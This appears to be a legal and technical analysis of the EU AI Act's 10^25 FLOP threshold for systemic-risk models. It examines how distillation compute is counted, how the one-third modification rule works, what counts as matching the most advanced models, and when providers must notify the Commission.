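To match a more expensive model, a laboratory with less compute needs an advantage that its richer competitors lack. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho found only one clear advantage, distillation, and guessed that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. Laboratories with little compute do invent good methods, but richer ones have more researchers and can run more experiments. Either side can copy the other, and a laboratory that publishes its models is especially easy to copy.

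The gap also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, from August 2026, describes cycles in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance such as reasoning, and the others then work out what it did and narrow the gap. A model trained with less compute has its best chance of matching the leaders late in a cycle, when the current methods are widely known and no laboratory has found the next advance.

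### How large the gap is now

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag was longer in particular fields, at about seven months for visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

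But an open-weight model can still exceed the threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its training passes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used almost that many for the much smaller Kimi K2, and DeepSeek used twice as many for V4-Pro. Kimi K3 is therefore probably over the threshold. So is K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as a version of K3 with further post-training. The lag for models below the threshold is probably longer than 93 days.

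The amount of compute used to train the leading closed models is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's table from May 2026 gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 2025, it lists 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, and marks both as speculative. Epoch AI projected from the growth in training runs that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and the leading models of 2026 are likely to be among them.

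When a company publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

These figures don't fit together very well. If followers had a tenth of the leaders' compute and were only four months behind, efficiency would have to improve a thousandfold a year, far more than even MIRI estimates. Perhaps distillation helps more than Ho thinks, or the followers' models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. The compute gap may also be smaller than the speculative figures imply, especially for the open-weight models at the top of the rankings.

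### Which models are probably below the threshold

Several capable models have estimates well under 10^25 FLOP. The compute figures and index scores are Epoch AI's, with GPT-5.2 for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
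| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | No estimate | 154 |

Kimi K2.5 came closest, scoring about six points below a model released the month before, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap. The leading models' scores then rose further, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026.

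A more recent candidate is *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source model from November with 23 billion active parameters. Pre-training it would take about 72 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so it is very probably below the threshold. On one benchmark of tool use, it beat GPT-5.6 Terra running at high effort and approached Claude Sonnet 5. It was weaker at browsing the web. Neither of those closed models was its developer's strongest, so K2-Horizon hasn't matched the frontier, but it is fairly close on some tasks.

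DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the hardest model to place above or below the threshold. It has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training alone. That leaves 3% of the threshold for the specialists, the reinforcement learning and the final merging, which also count toward the total. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, is about 40% higher than the pre-training figure for the original. A similar increase would bring V4-Pro to roughly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that it was three to six months behind the best models.

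## How does distillation count towards the threshold?

In distillation, a student model is trained on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. This lets a developer that can't afford a very large training run benefit from another developer's. Training the teacher takes most of the computation, but the European Commission doesn't count it towards the student's total. A student can therefore come close to the capabilities of a model trained with several times 10^25 FLOP while staying below the threshold.

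### What the student learns from the teacher

In the simpler form of distillation, the teacher generates text, such as worked solutions to problems, and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. The student's developer needs only the teacher's output, so anyone who can use the teacher through an online interface can do this.

The other form uses the teacher's output probabilities. Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%, and the student learns to reproduce all the probabilities, not just the most likely word. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that with a strong teacher, this can add more capability per FLOP of student training, and that the usual compute measures don't account for this. The developer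 normally needs the teacher's weights, because commercial interfaces return text and at most a few of the probabilities.

Both forms can work very well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The same base model reached 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of the second form, in which an 8-billion-parameter student wrote its own answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. The student scored 74.4% on the same competition, compared with 67.6% after reinforcement learning, which used about ten times as much chip time.

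Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Google, describes the transfer as having "minimal performance loss". That is roughly true of competition mathematics, but DeepSeek's student was further behind on graduate-level science questions, scoring 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. A student also needs a frontier teacher to reach the frontier, and neither of these students was among the best models of its time.

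Distillation is common enough to have caused a diplomatic dispute. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), one US official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

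### The counting rules

In Annex A.1 of the Guidelines, the European Commission starts from the principle that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. Providers count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. They also exclude the compute used to train the teacher models, which the Guidelines call "parent model(s) used in distillation".

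A provider that reuses an existing model's weights has to count all the compute used to train them, whereas a provider that only distils the model counts at most the compute used to run it.

Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, is trained on 20 trillion tokens and then generates 10 trillion tokens for a student model. The provider keeps the best trillion, discards the rest and publishes none of the 10 trillion. The student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the trillion from the teacher. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter instead of the six needed for training.

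| Computation | Calculation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the private tokens | 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) | 4.8 × 10^25 | No |

The student's total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, although training the teacher took almost five times the threshold. Without the rule on discarded samples, the provider would count only the trillion tokens it kept, and the total would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

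The Commission allows a 30% error, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25. This margin sets how accurate an estimate has to be and doesn't move the threshold, so a provider whose good-faith estimate is 9.8 × 10^24 hasn't met it. But the Commission also expects a notification when the provider can foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. Another 250 billion tokens from the teacher, an increase of 2.5%, would bring the total to 10^25. A provider this close would be wise to replace its rough estimate with a figure calculated from its logs.

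Several choices that barely affect the student's capabilities can change the total by far more than the error margin. If the teacher is a mixture of experts with 40 billion active parameters, generating the same 10 trillion tokens takes only 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Publishing the data might remove the compute used to generate it from the total. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text a provider finds on the web, but less so for text it generated itself with a known amount of compute, and the exclusion doesn't distinguish between the two. It is also unclear whether the nine trillion discarded tokens would count if the provider published only the trillion it kept. Few companies would give competitors a valuable dataset just to lower their compute count, but a developer that already publishes its training data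 would benefit automatically.

The rule on discarded data can also be unclear. The Commission excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the provider discards the results. A provider that generates a trillion tokens, finds them useless and starts again with better prompts can leave out the compute used for the first trillion. But if it keeps even a few good samples from that trillion, it has to count the compute used to generate all of them. In practice, developers generate data in many small rounds, so it won't always be obvious whether a discarded round was a failed experiment or part of the selection.

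### When the teacher supplies probabilities

Suppose the teacher writes nothing, and instead supplies its probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens of the student's training text. Google trained its smaller Gemma 2 models in a similar way in 2024. The teacher has to process every token once:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That alone is over the threshold, and adding the student's training gives 1.38 × 10^25. No example in Annex A.1 covers this case. A provider could argue that it generated no synthetic data, because the text already existed, and that the exclusion for parent models shows the Commission wanted to leave out teacher models.

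The better reading is that the compute used for the teacher's forward passes counts. The exclusion covers only compute used "to train" parent models, and these passes run the teacher without training it. The general rule covers compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, as these passes do, because each update to the student depends on how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities are also new data that the provider generated and kept private, even if the underlying text is public.

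On this reading, two equally capable students of the same teacher could end up on opposite sides of the threshold because one learned from 10 trillion tokens of private text and the other from the teacher's probabilities for 15 trillion tokens. The second student's provider could also get below the threshold by using the teacher's probabilities for only 10 trillion tokens and training on the other 5 trillion in the ordinary way.

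### When the teacher belongs to another company

A provider that buys text from another firm's model through an interface knows roughly how many tokens it bought. It usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, or how many of them are active, so it can't calculate the compute used to generate the text. If it buys a finished dataset, it may also not know how many samples the seller discarded.

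The EU AI Office's working paper for the public consultation, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), addressed this problem by proposing to accept "reasonable estimates" where precise information was impractical to obtain, as long as the provider documented its method. The final Annex has no equivalent passage. That leaves the general 30% margin and the expectation that the provider will document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

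A provider that can only guess a teacher's size cannot honestly claim to estimate the teacher's compute to within 30%. But the margin applies to the total, and generating text bought through an interface is usually a small part of that, since a trillion tokens at $10 per million would cost $10 million. If the 20-billion-parameter student above used a trillion bought tokens and no other synthetic data, the teacher would need more than 4 trillion active parameters to push the total over 10^25, about forty times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The provider can therefore assume an implausibly large teacher and check that the total stays below the threshold. This doesn't work for a student that is already close to the threshold. If the student's own training took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a trillion tokens from a teacher with 250 billion active parameters would bring the total to 10^25.

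The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, but Annex A.1 does not, so the compute counts the same whether or not the teacher model's owner agreed. However, a provider that broke another company's terms of service has a reason not to document where its data came from.

### When a provider distils its own larger model

Paragraph 23 of the Guidelines complicates the case where one company owns both models. In it, the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and interprets "model" in "a broad sense". It treats anything the same provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model. If the student counts as a later development of the teacher, it is part of a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies.

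Annex A.1 seems to contradict this. It excludes the parent model's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission considered the case where teacher and student are the same model and still excluded the teacher's training. Read literally, the exclusion would let a provider subtract a model's own pre-training whenever the model had learned from an earlier version of itself, which the Commission can't have intended.

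The two passages fit together reasonably well if the student's own training decides the matter. The student in the example started from scratch and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is a large pre-training run. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), a law firm's commentary, treats such a run as the only event that gives the original provider a new model. The student would then be a separate model, and the exclusion would apply to its teacher. If the provider instead made the student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining the rest, the student would contain the teacher's weights, and the full 4.8 × 10^25 would count. A small student trained briefly from scratch on only the teacher's outputs is harder to classify. It has no real pre-training run of its own, so paragraph 23 points towards treating it as a version of the teacher.

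Another law firm, DLA Piper, goes further in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), stating that distilled versions of a model must take into account the compute used to create the original. The firm was discussing the 10^23 test for general-purpose models, not the 10^25 threshold, but in either context its reading is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for parent models. The reading works only for students that are versions of the teacher under paragraph 23.

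If the teacher model is on the market, its provider should already have notified the Commission about it, and the AI Office can ask about smaller models derived from it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a developer trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student.

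The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market may resolve this. One is a model that a company uses only internally, if what it sells to others depends on that use. A teacher that produces the training data for a commercial model arguably fits that description. If it does, the provider would have to notify the Commission about the teacher itself. But the example more naturally covers a model that a company runs every day to deliver its service, and a teacher may have finished producing training data months before the student goes on sale.

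### The one-third rule

Under a separate rule in the Guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead uses a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. If the original has systemic risk and the modification exceeds the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company has to notify the Commission.

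The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. The AI Office proposed a similar rule for original providers in its working paper, but Orrick notes that the final text leaves it out.

The modification rule doesn't cover ordinary distillation either, because training a new student on a teacher's outputs leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. The rule applies only when the student starts as someone else's model, as in DeepSeek's experiment with Alibaba's. The new training compute is then compared with the compute used to train that base model, and the teacher is ignored. For example, fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's text takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If the base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the limit is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 600 times as much.

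So a company could greatly improve an open model through distillation without coming near the limit. DLA Piper reports seeing fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company whose distilled model suddenly rivals the best ones could therefore still be its provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells modifiers that they become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, and most will not go on to consider the underlying test.

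The final text also has a gap that the working paper didn't. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is over the threshold, but the modification used less than a third of the original compute. The AI Office had proposed to treat the modifier as a provider with systemic-risk duties whenever the combined total passed 10^25 and it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure. The Commission dropped that condition, so the numerical test no longer requires anyone to notify it of the combined model.

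### Proposals to count the teacher

Before the Commission published Annex A.1, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two ways to close the gap. One is to apply the extra duties to every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the developer has released the teacher. The other is to lower the threshold for models that use distillation or similar techniques by the amount of compute those techniques save. They estimate that the techniques reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten, which would put the EU threshold for these models at 10^24 FLOP.

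The first proposal would stop the incognito teacher if the regulator could find out about it. But it would also cover a one-billion-parameter phone model that had learned from a frontier teacher, even though such a model is far less capable than frontier models. The proposal would also have to define how much teacher text makes a model a student, since AI-written text is all over the web and ends up in nearly everyone's training data. And a company using another firm's model often couldn't tell whether the rule applied, because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

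The evidence for the tenfold figure behind the second proposal is weak. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In another, developers trained a small student with a fiftieth of the compute. Some of the other examples compare the sizes of teacher and student rather than the compute needed for equal capability. All of this evidence predates 2025, and much of it comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these experiments weren't designed to measure compute savings.

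A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would also cover a great many models. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens passes it at about 11 billion parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the burden on regulators was manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above that level by the end of 2024, but the number has surely grown since. Most of these models would be much less capable than the best ones, and their providers would have to prove this for each model under Article 52(2).

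The Commission could start counting the teacher model's training compute by revising the Guidelines, since it has said that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. But a provider would have a good argument that this compute falls outside both Article 51(2), which refers to the computation used for a model's own training, and recital 111, which mentions generating synthetic data but not training the model that generates it. Lowering the threshold is legally safer, because Article 51(3) expressly allows the Commission to amend it by delegated act.

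A middle course would be to require providers to disclose their teacher models without adding the teachers' compute to the total. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates by default and allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria. Disclosure would fit that approach. A provider just below the threshold would tell the AI Office which teacher models it had used and how many tokens they had supplied, and the Office could then decide whether the student model was worth testing.

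## What counts as matching the most advanced models, and when would a provider know?

A provider can compare its training compute with the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but there is no equivalent figure for capability. Article 3(64) sets the required capability at the level "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", without specifying which models those are or how close a match has to be. If the duty to notify depends on capability, a provider below the threshold has to decide both points for its own model and then work out which day the two-week notification period began.

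### Which models belong in the comparison

In paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, the European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the most advanced models". The plural "models" implies a leading group, so a model can qualify even if one rival is better, but the Commission doesn't say how large the group is. Hardly any model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold would be in a group of three, but several might be in a group of 20, the upper end of the range that Erben and colleagues wanted a compute threshold to pick out.

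A provider also can't define the most advanced models as a group that includes every model matching one of its members. Suppose the best model scores 166 on some index, and two models match if they are within three points of each other. A model at 163 matches the best one, a model at 160 matches the one at 163, and after a few more steps a mediocre model counts as one of the most advanced. Each model has to be compared with a fixed reference point, such as the best model or the tenth best.

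Models sold only outside the EU should probably count. The Act excludes models still in development, but a model on sale in the United States is past that stage, even if its provider has no duties in Europe.

The exclusion keeps out models still in development. It is less clear whether it keeps out a finished model that a company uses only internally, say to write its own software. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that leaving such models outside the Act could clash with the purpose of its rules on scope and distort enforcement. If the Act does cover them, they could also count among the most advanced models and raise the level that other providers' models must match. But other companies can't compare their models with one whose results are secret, and "recorded" suggests documented results. A provider whose model matches the best public ones would be unwise to assume it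 falls short because a rival is rumoured to have a better unreleased model.

### On average, in every field or in one

Article 3(64) contains no rule for combining capabilities either. The invented scores below show how much depends on the choice.

| Field | Leading model A | Leading model B | Below-threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 84 | 86 |
| Coding | 82 | 88 | 84 |
| Cybersecurity | 75 | 70 | 60 |
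| Biology | 71 | 78 | 78 |
| Average | 79.5 | 80 | 77 |

If a model had to equal the best score in every field, the below-threshold model would fail, but so would both leaders, since each trails the other somewhere. No model would qualify, which can't be what lawmakers wanted. If one field were enough, the below-threshold model would qualify through biology, where it ties with model B, but so would a mediocre model that wrote the best Estonian poetry. If the test were the average score, the result would depend on how close a match has to be, since the below-threshold model is 2.5 points behind model A.

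The average fits the Act best. The Commission's phrase "amongst the most advanced models" refers to whole models, not single skills, and under recital 111 the tools for judging capabilities should be strong predictors of generality. But an average can obscure the risks that most worried lawmakers. The 60 in cybersecurity lowers the model's average without making it less capable in biology, and a model that matches the leading models at helping someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking.

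A careful provider would therefore compare its model with the most advanced models, first on overall capability and then separately in the fields most clearly linked to systemic risk. Matching them in one of those fields probably doesn't satisfy Article 51(1)(a) by itself, but it would give the Commission a good reason to consider designating the model.

### A level that moves

In paragraph 38, the Commission expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", so a model can qualify when it comes out and fall behind within months. Suppose a company had released a model in January 2026 that scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, the same as GPT-5.2, one of the leading models at the time. By September, it would have been 12 points behind the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which had reached 166. That is twice the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

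Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, assume that a model leaves the class once newer models overtake it, and they object to this result. In what they call the "moving target problem", a new release by one company takes another company's model out of the class, although the older model is as risky as before and people use it in the same ways. The wording of Article 51(1)(a) gives their assumption some support, because it is in the present tense, and a model that has fallen behind no longer "has" high-impact capabilities.

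But the European Commission's text of Article 52 gives a provider no right to have a model removed from the class later if it entered this way. A provider can contest the classification only "with its notification". It can request a reassessment under paragraph 5 only if the Commission designated the model under paragraph 4, and then only after six months. So a provider that notifies voluntarily has a weaker right to removal than one that waits for the Commission to designate its model. The Commission could still remove an outdated model from its public list on its own initiative.

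The problem mostly affects models below the threshold. A model's training compute can't fall, so the presumption for a model above 10^25 FLOP doesn't lapse with age. GPT-4 is still above the threshold more than three years after its release, even though many models trained with far less compute are now better.

When progress among the leading models slows, other models catch up and the leading group grows. Hacker and colleagues note that it becomes unclear during such plateaus which models are the most advanced. A model trained with little compute is also most likely to match the leaders during these periods, so the definition is least clear when providers of such models most need it.

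### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

A model could match the most advanced models and still be fairly harmless. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the systemic-risk class but not sufficient. They concede that Article 51(1) seems to make them sufficient, since a model belongs to the class if it meets "any" of the listed conditions. But they object that this reading would classify a model as systemically risky even if near-perfect guardrails stopped it from doing serious harm. They conclude that the model must also present a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), which must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale.

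Hacker and colleagues interpret "specific" by the level of risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk is specific if it is much higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. If the word referred to whole categories of risk, hardly anything would be specific to the best models, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Interpreting it by level wouldn't help many providers below the threshold, because a model that really matches the most advanced ones will usually carry the same increased risk.

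Article 52(2) partly supports their argument. It lets a provider show that its model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", which makes sense only if a model can have high-impact capabilities without presenting systemic risk. The Commission agrees that models with these capabilities "typically" present systemic risks, but that there may be exceptions.

But under the Act, the provider must prove the exception, and if the proof fails, Article 52(3) keeps the model in the class. If a lack of risk kept a model out automatically, the provider would have nothing to apply for. Their view is also hard to reconcile with Recital 111, under which a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Their example of a model with near-perfect guardrails relies on the one kind of argument that the Commission has expressly ruled out.

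The better view is that high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the class, and that Article 52(2) is a way out of it. The disagreement hardly matters for notification, because on the capability reading the duty to notify depends on capabilities alone. A provider that agreed with Hacker and colleagues would still have to notify, and could argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the class.

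### ESM3, a narrow but advanced model

A model can also be among the world's best at one kind of task and useless for most others. ESM3, which the US company EvolutionaryScale introduced in June 2024, works on proteins. During training, the developers hid parts of each protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and functional description, and the model learned to fill them in. A user can therefore specify a few features of a protein and have ESM3 propose the rest. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used it in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein, and showed in the laboratory that it glows.

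Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) want the Act's risk duties to apply to models like ESM3, but conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that they currently don't. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing and weaponising a pathogen. These ratings are subjective, and they cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk.

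The obstacle is that a model has to be general-purpose before it can be classed as having systemic risk, and the Act doesn't define the "significant generality" this requires. Recital 98 helps the case for ESM3, because it associates generality with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training. The Guidelines count against ESM3, because their rule of thumb requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues take "language" to mean human language, which ESM3 doesn't process or generate. The Commission also includes models of "physical systems" in its examples of models that are too narrow.

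Designation doesn't get around this, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, even though Annex XIII lets it consider biological sequences as a type of input and output. Paragraph 20 of the Guidelines does allow for exceptional models that are general without meeting the rule of thumb, but to use that exception, the Commission would have to accept that designing many kinds of protein amounts to a wide range of distinct tasks.

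Qureshi and colleagues also state that the smallest ESM3 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a mistake. Even if the model had trained once on all 771 billion unique tokens in the full dataset, the usual formula would give far less:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The figure belongs to the largest version, as EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the company's announcement, also indicates. Hayes and colleagues give the compute for each size:

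| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, shorter run | About 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | No |
| 1.4 billion, longer run | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | No |
| 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | No |
| 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes |

The correction strengthens the conclusion that ESM3 is outside the Act, because the two smaller sizes fail the compute requirement in the Commission's rule of thumb as well as the language requirement. But it weakens one of the remedies Qureshi and colleagues suggest, which is for the Commission to drop the language requirement. That change alone would bring in only the largest version, which users can reach only through an interface with safety filters. The 1.4-billion-parameter version, which anyone can download and which their risk analysis is about,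 would still have less than 3% of the required compute.

The generality requirement excludes specialised models such as ESM3 before anyone compares them with the most advanced models under Article 3(64). Without that requirement, ESM3 might well pass a test that covered only one field, since in 2024 it was probably better at designing proteins than any general-purpose model.

### Knowing before the model exists

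Under Article 52(1), the two-week notification period starts when the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". For the second trigger, a provider has to forecast the model's capabilities because it has no finished model to test.

The Commission already accepts such forecasts from providers that contest the presumption, "for example based on scaling analyses" (Guidelines, paragraph 35). In a scaling analysis, the developer trains a series of small models with the planned method and measures each model's error in predicting text. It fits a curve to the results, extends it to the compute of the full run, and uses results from earlier models to convert the predicted error into benchmark scores. If the Commission accepts this as evidence that a model will fall short of the most advanced models, it could hardly ignore a forecast that a model will match them.

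These forecasts are not very precise, however. Erben and colleagues write that compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Post-training can also greatly improve specific skills with little extra compute, so a curve based on pre-training misses part of the gain. A provider also has to forecast its competitors' progress. In January 2026, a laboratory that correctly predicted a score of 160 for its September release might have expected to lead the field, since GPT-5.2 had 154, but it would have finished six points behind GPT-6 Astra.

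Erben and colleagues examined when a developer knows enough to notify, but only for compute. They list six stages, starting with infrastructure planning three to twelve months before training and finishing at the end of the run. They recommend notifying at the fourth, when the developer has finished its scaling experiments and committed chips to the main run. They give inconsistent estimates of how early this is. In their timeline they place it between a few days and two weeks before training, but in their summary they mention both one to three weeks and three to four weeks.

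That stage works for compute because the developer has a nearly final plan and has not yet spent most of the money, but it's too early to judge capability. Erben and colleagues warn that a provider would struggle at that point to show that its model poses no systemic risk, because the model doesn't exist yet. For the same reason, a provider would struggle to show that its model will match the best ones. They also propose follow-up reports after training and once the model is final, which is when the provider of a below-threshold model would have something to report.

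### A dated example

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to release it in the EU in spring 2027. The model turns out to match the best ones available. Under the Commission's current position, none of the dates below would start the two-week notification period, because the model never reaches a compute threshold. On the capability reading, there is an argument for each date.

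| Date in 2027 | Event | Reason to start the two weeks | Notification due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Pre-training ends | A forecast makes a match likely | 29 January |
| 12 March | Reinforcement learning ends | The model now has the capabilities, though nobody has measured them | 26 March |
| 22 March | First full internal test | The company learns of the match | 5 April |
| 12 April | Release | The model is now on the market | 26 April |
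| 10 May | Outside test | An independent laboratory confirms the match | 24 May |

January is probably too early. The company has a model that predicts text well but hasn't yet learned to reason through long problems, and it can only guess how much reinforcement learning will add. Under the Commission's standard for compute, a provider notifies once crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". If the same standard applied here, a confident forecast could be enough. But the wording of Article 52(1), "becomes known", is a good deal stricter.

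The choice between 12 and 22 March is harder. Whether the requirement "is met" doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, so the two weeks could begin when training ends, ten days before the company finds out. But the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in development, so an unreleased model arguably can't meet the requirement yet. On that reading, only the second trigger can apply before release, and it does depend on what the company knows.

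On this view, the period starts on 22 March, provided the company still intends to release the model. This seems the best reading, but the Commission might not accept it because it considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main pre-training run. A cautious company would notify by 26 March, which satisfies both readings. Either way, it shouldn't wait the full two weeks, because Article 52(1) requires notification "without delay".

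A rule based only on knowledge would give companies a reason not to test their models. The release date limits this incentive, because from 12 April the model is on the market and meets the requirement whether or not the company has tested it. But relying on the release date can also cause a company that did test its model to miss the deadline. Suppose the internal test had put the model slightly below the leaders, and the outside laboratory then found better prompts and showed that it matched them. On a literal reading, the notification period began on 12 April and ended on 26 April, two weeks before anyone knew this. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after release, but Article 52 makes no allowance for such late discoveries.

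A competitor's release can also change whether a model counts as one of the most advanced. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission looks at whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Suppose a rival releases a much better model on 2 April. A company that notified on 24 March would have had one of the best models in the world. If it waited until 5 April, it could argue that its model was no longer one of them, and explain the delay by saying that it wanted to repeat the tests.

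## Could a set of benchmarks decide the question?

A provider would face much less uncertainty if the Commission published a list of tests and the score that counts as a match. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for this. It combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and compares that number with a reference model's. Once a provider has its test results, the calculation takes a few minutes.

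The proposal is not Commission policy. The three researchers wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025 with a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They also left open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. A score above their cutoff therefore has no legal effect, though a provider may learn something about its model from the score.

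### From a table of scores to one number

The method begins with a basket of benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests of general skills that the field already accepts (more than 100 citations is one sign) and that the best models haven't nearly maxed out. They suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond: science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
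- MATH-level-5: the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics
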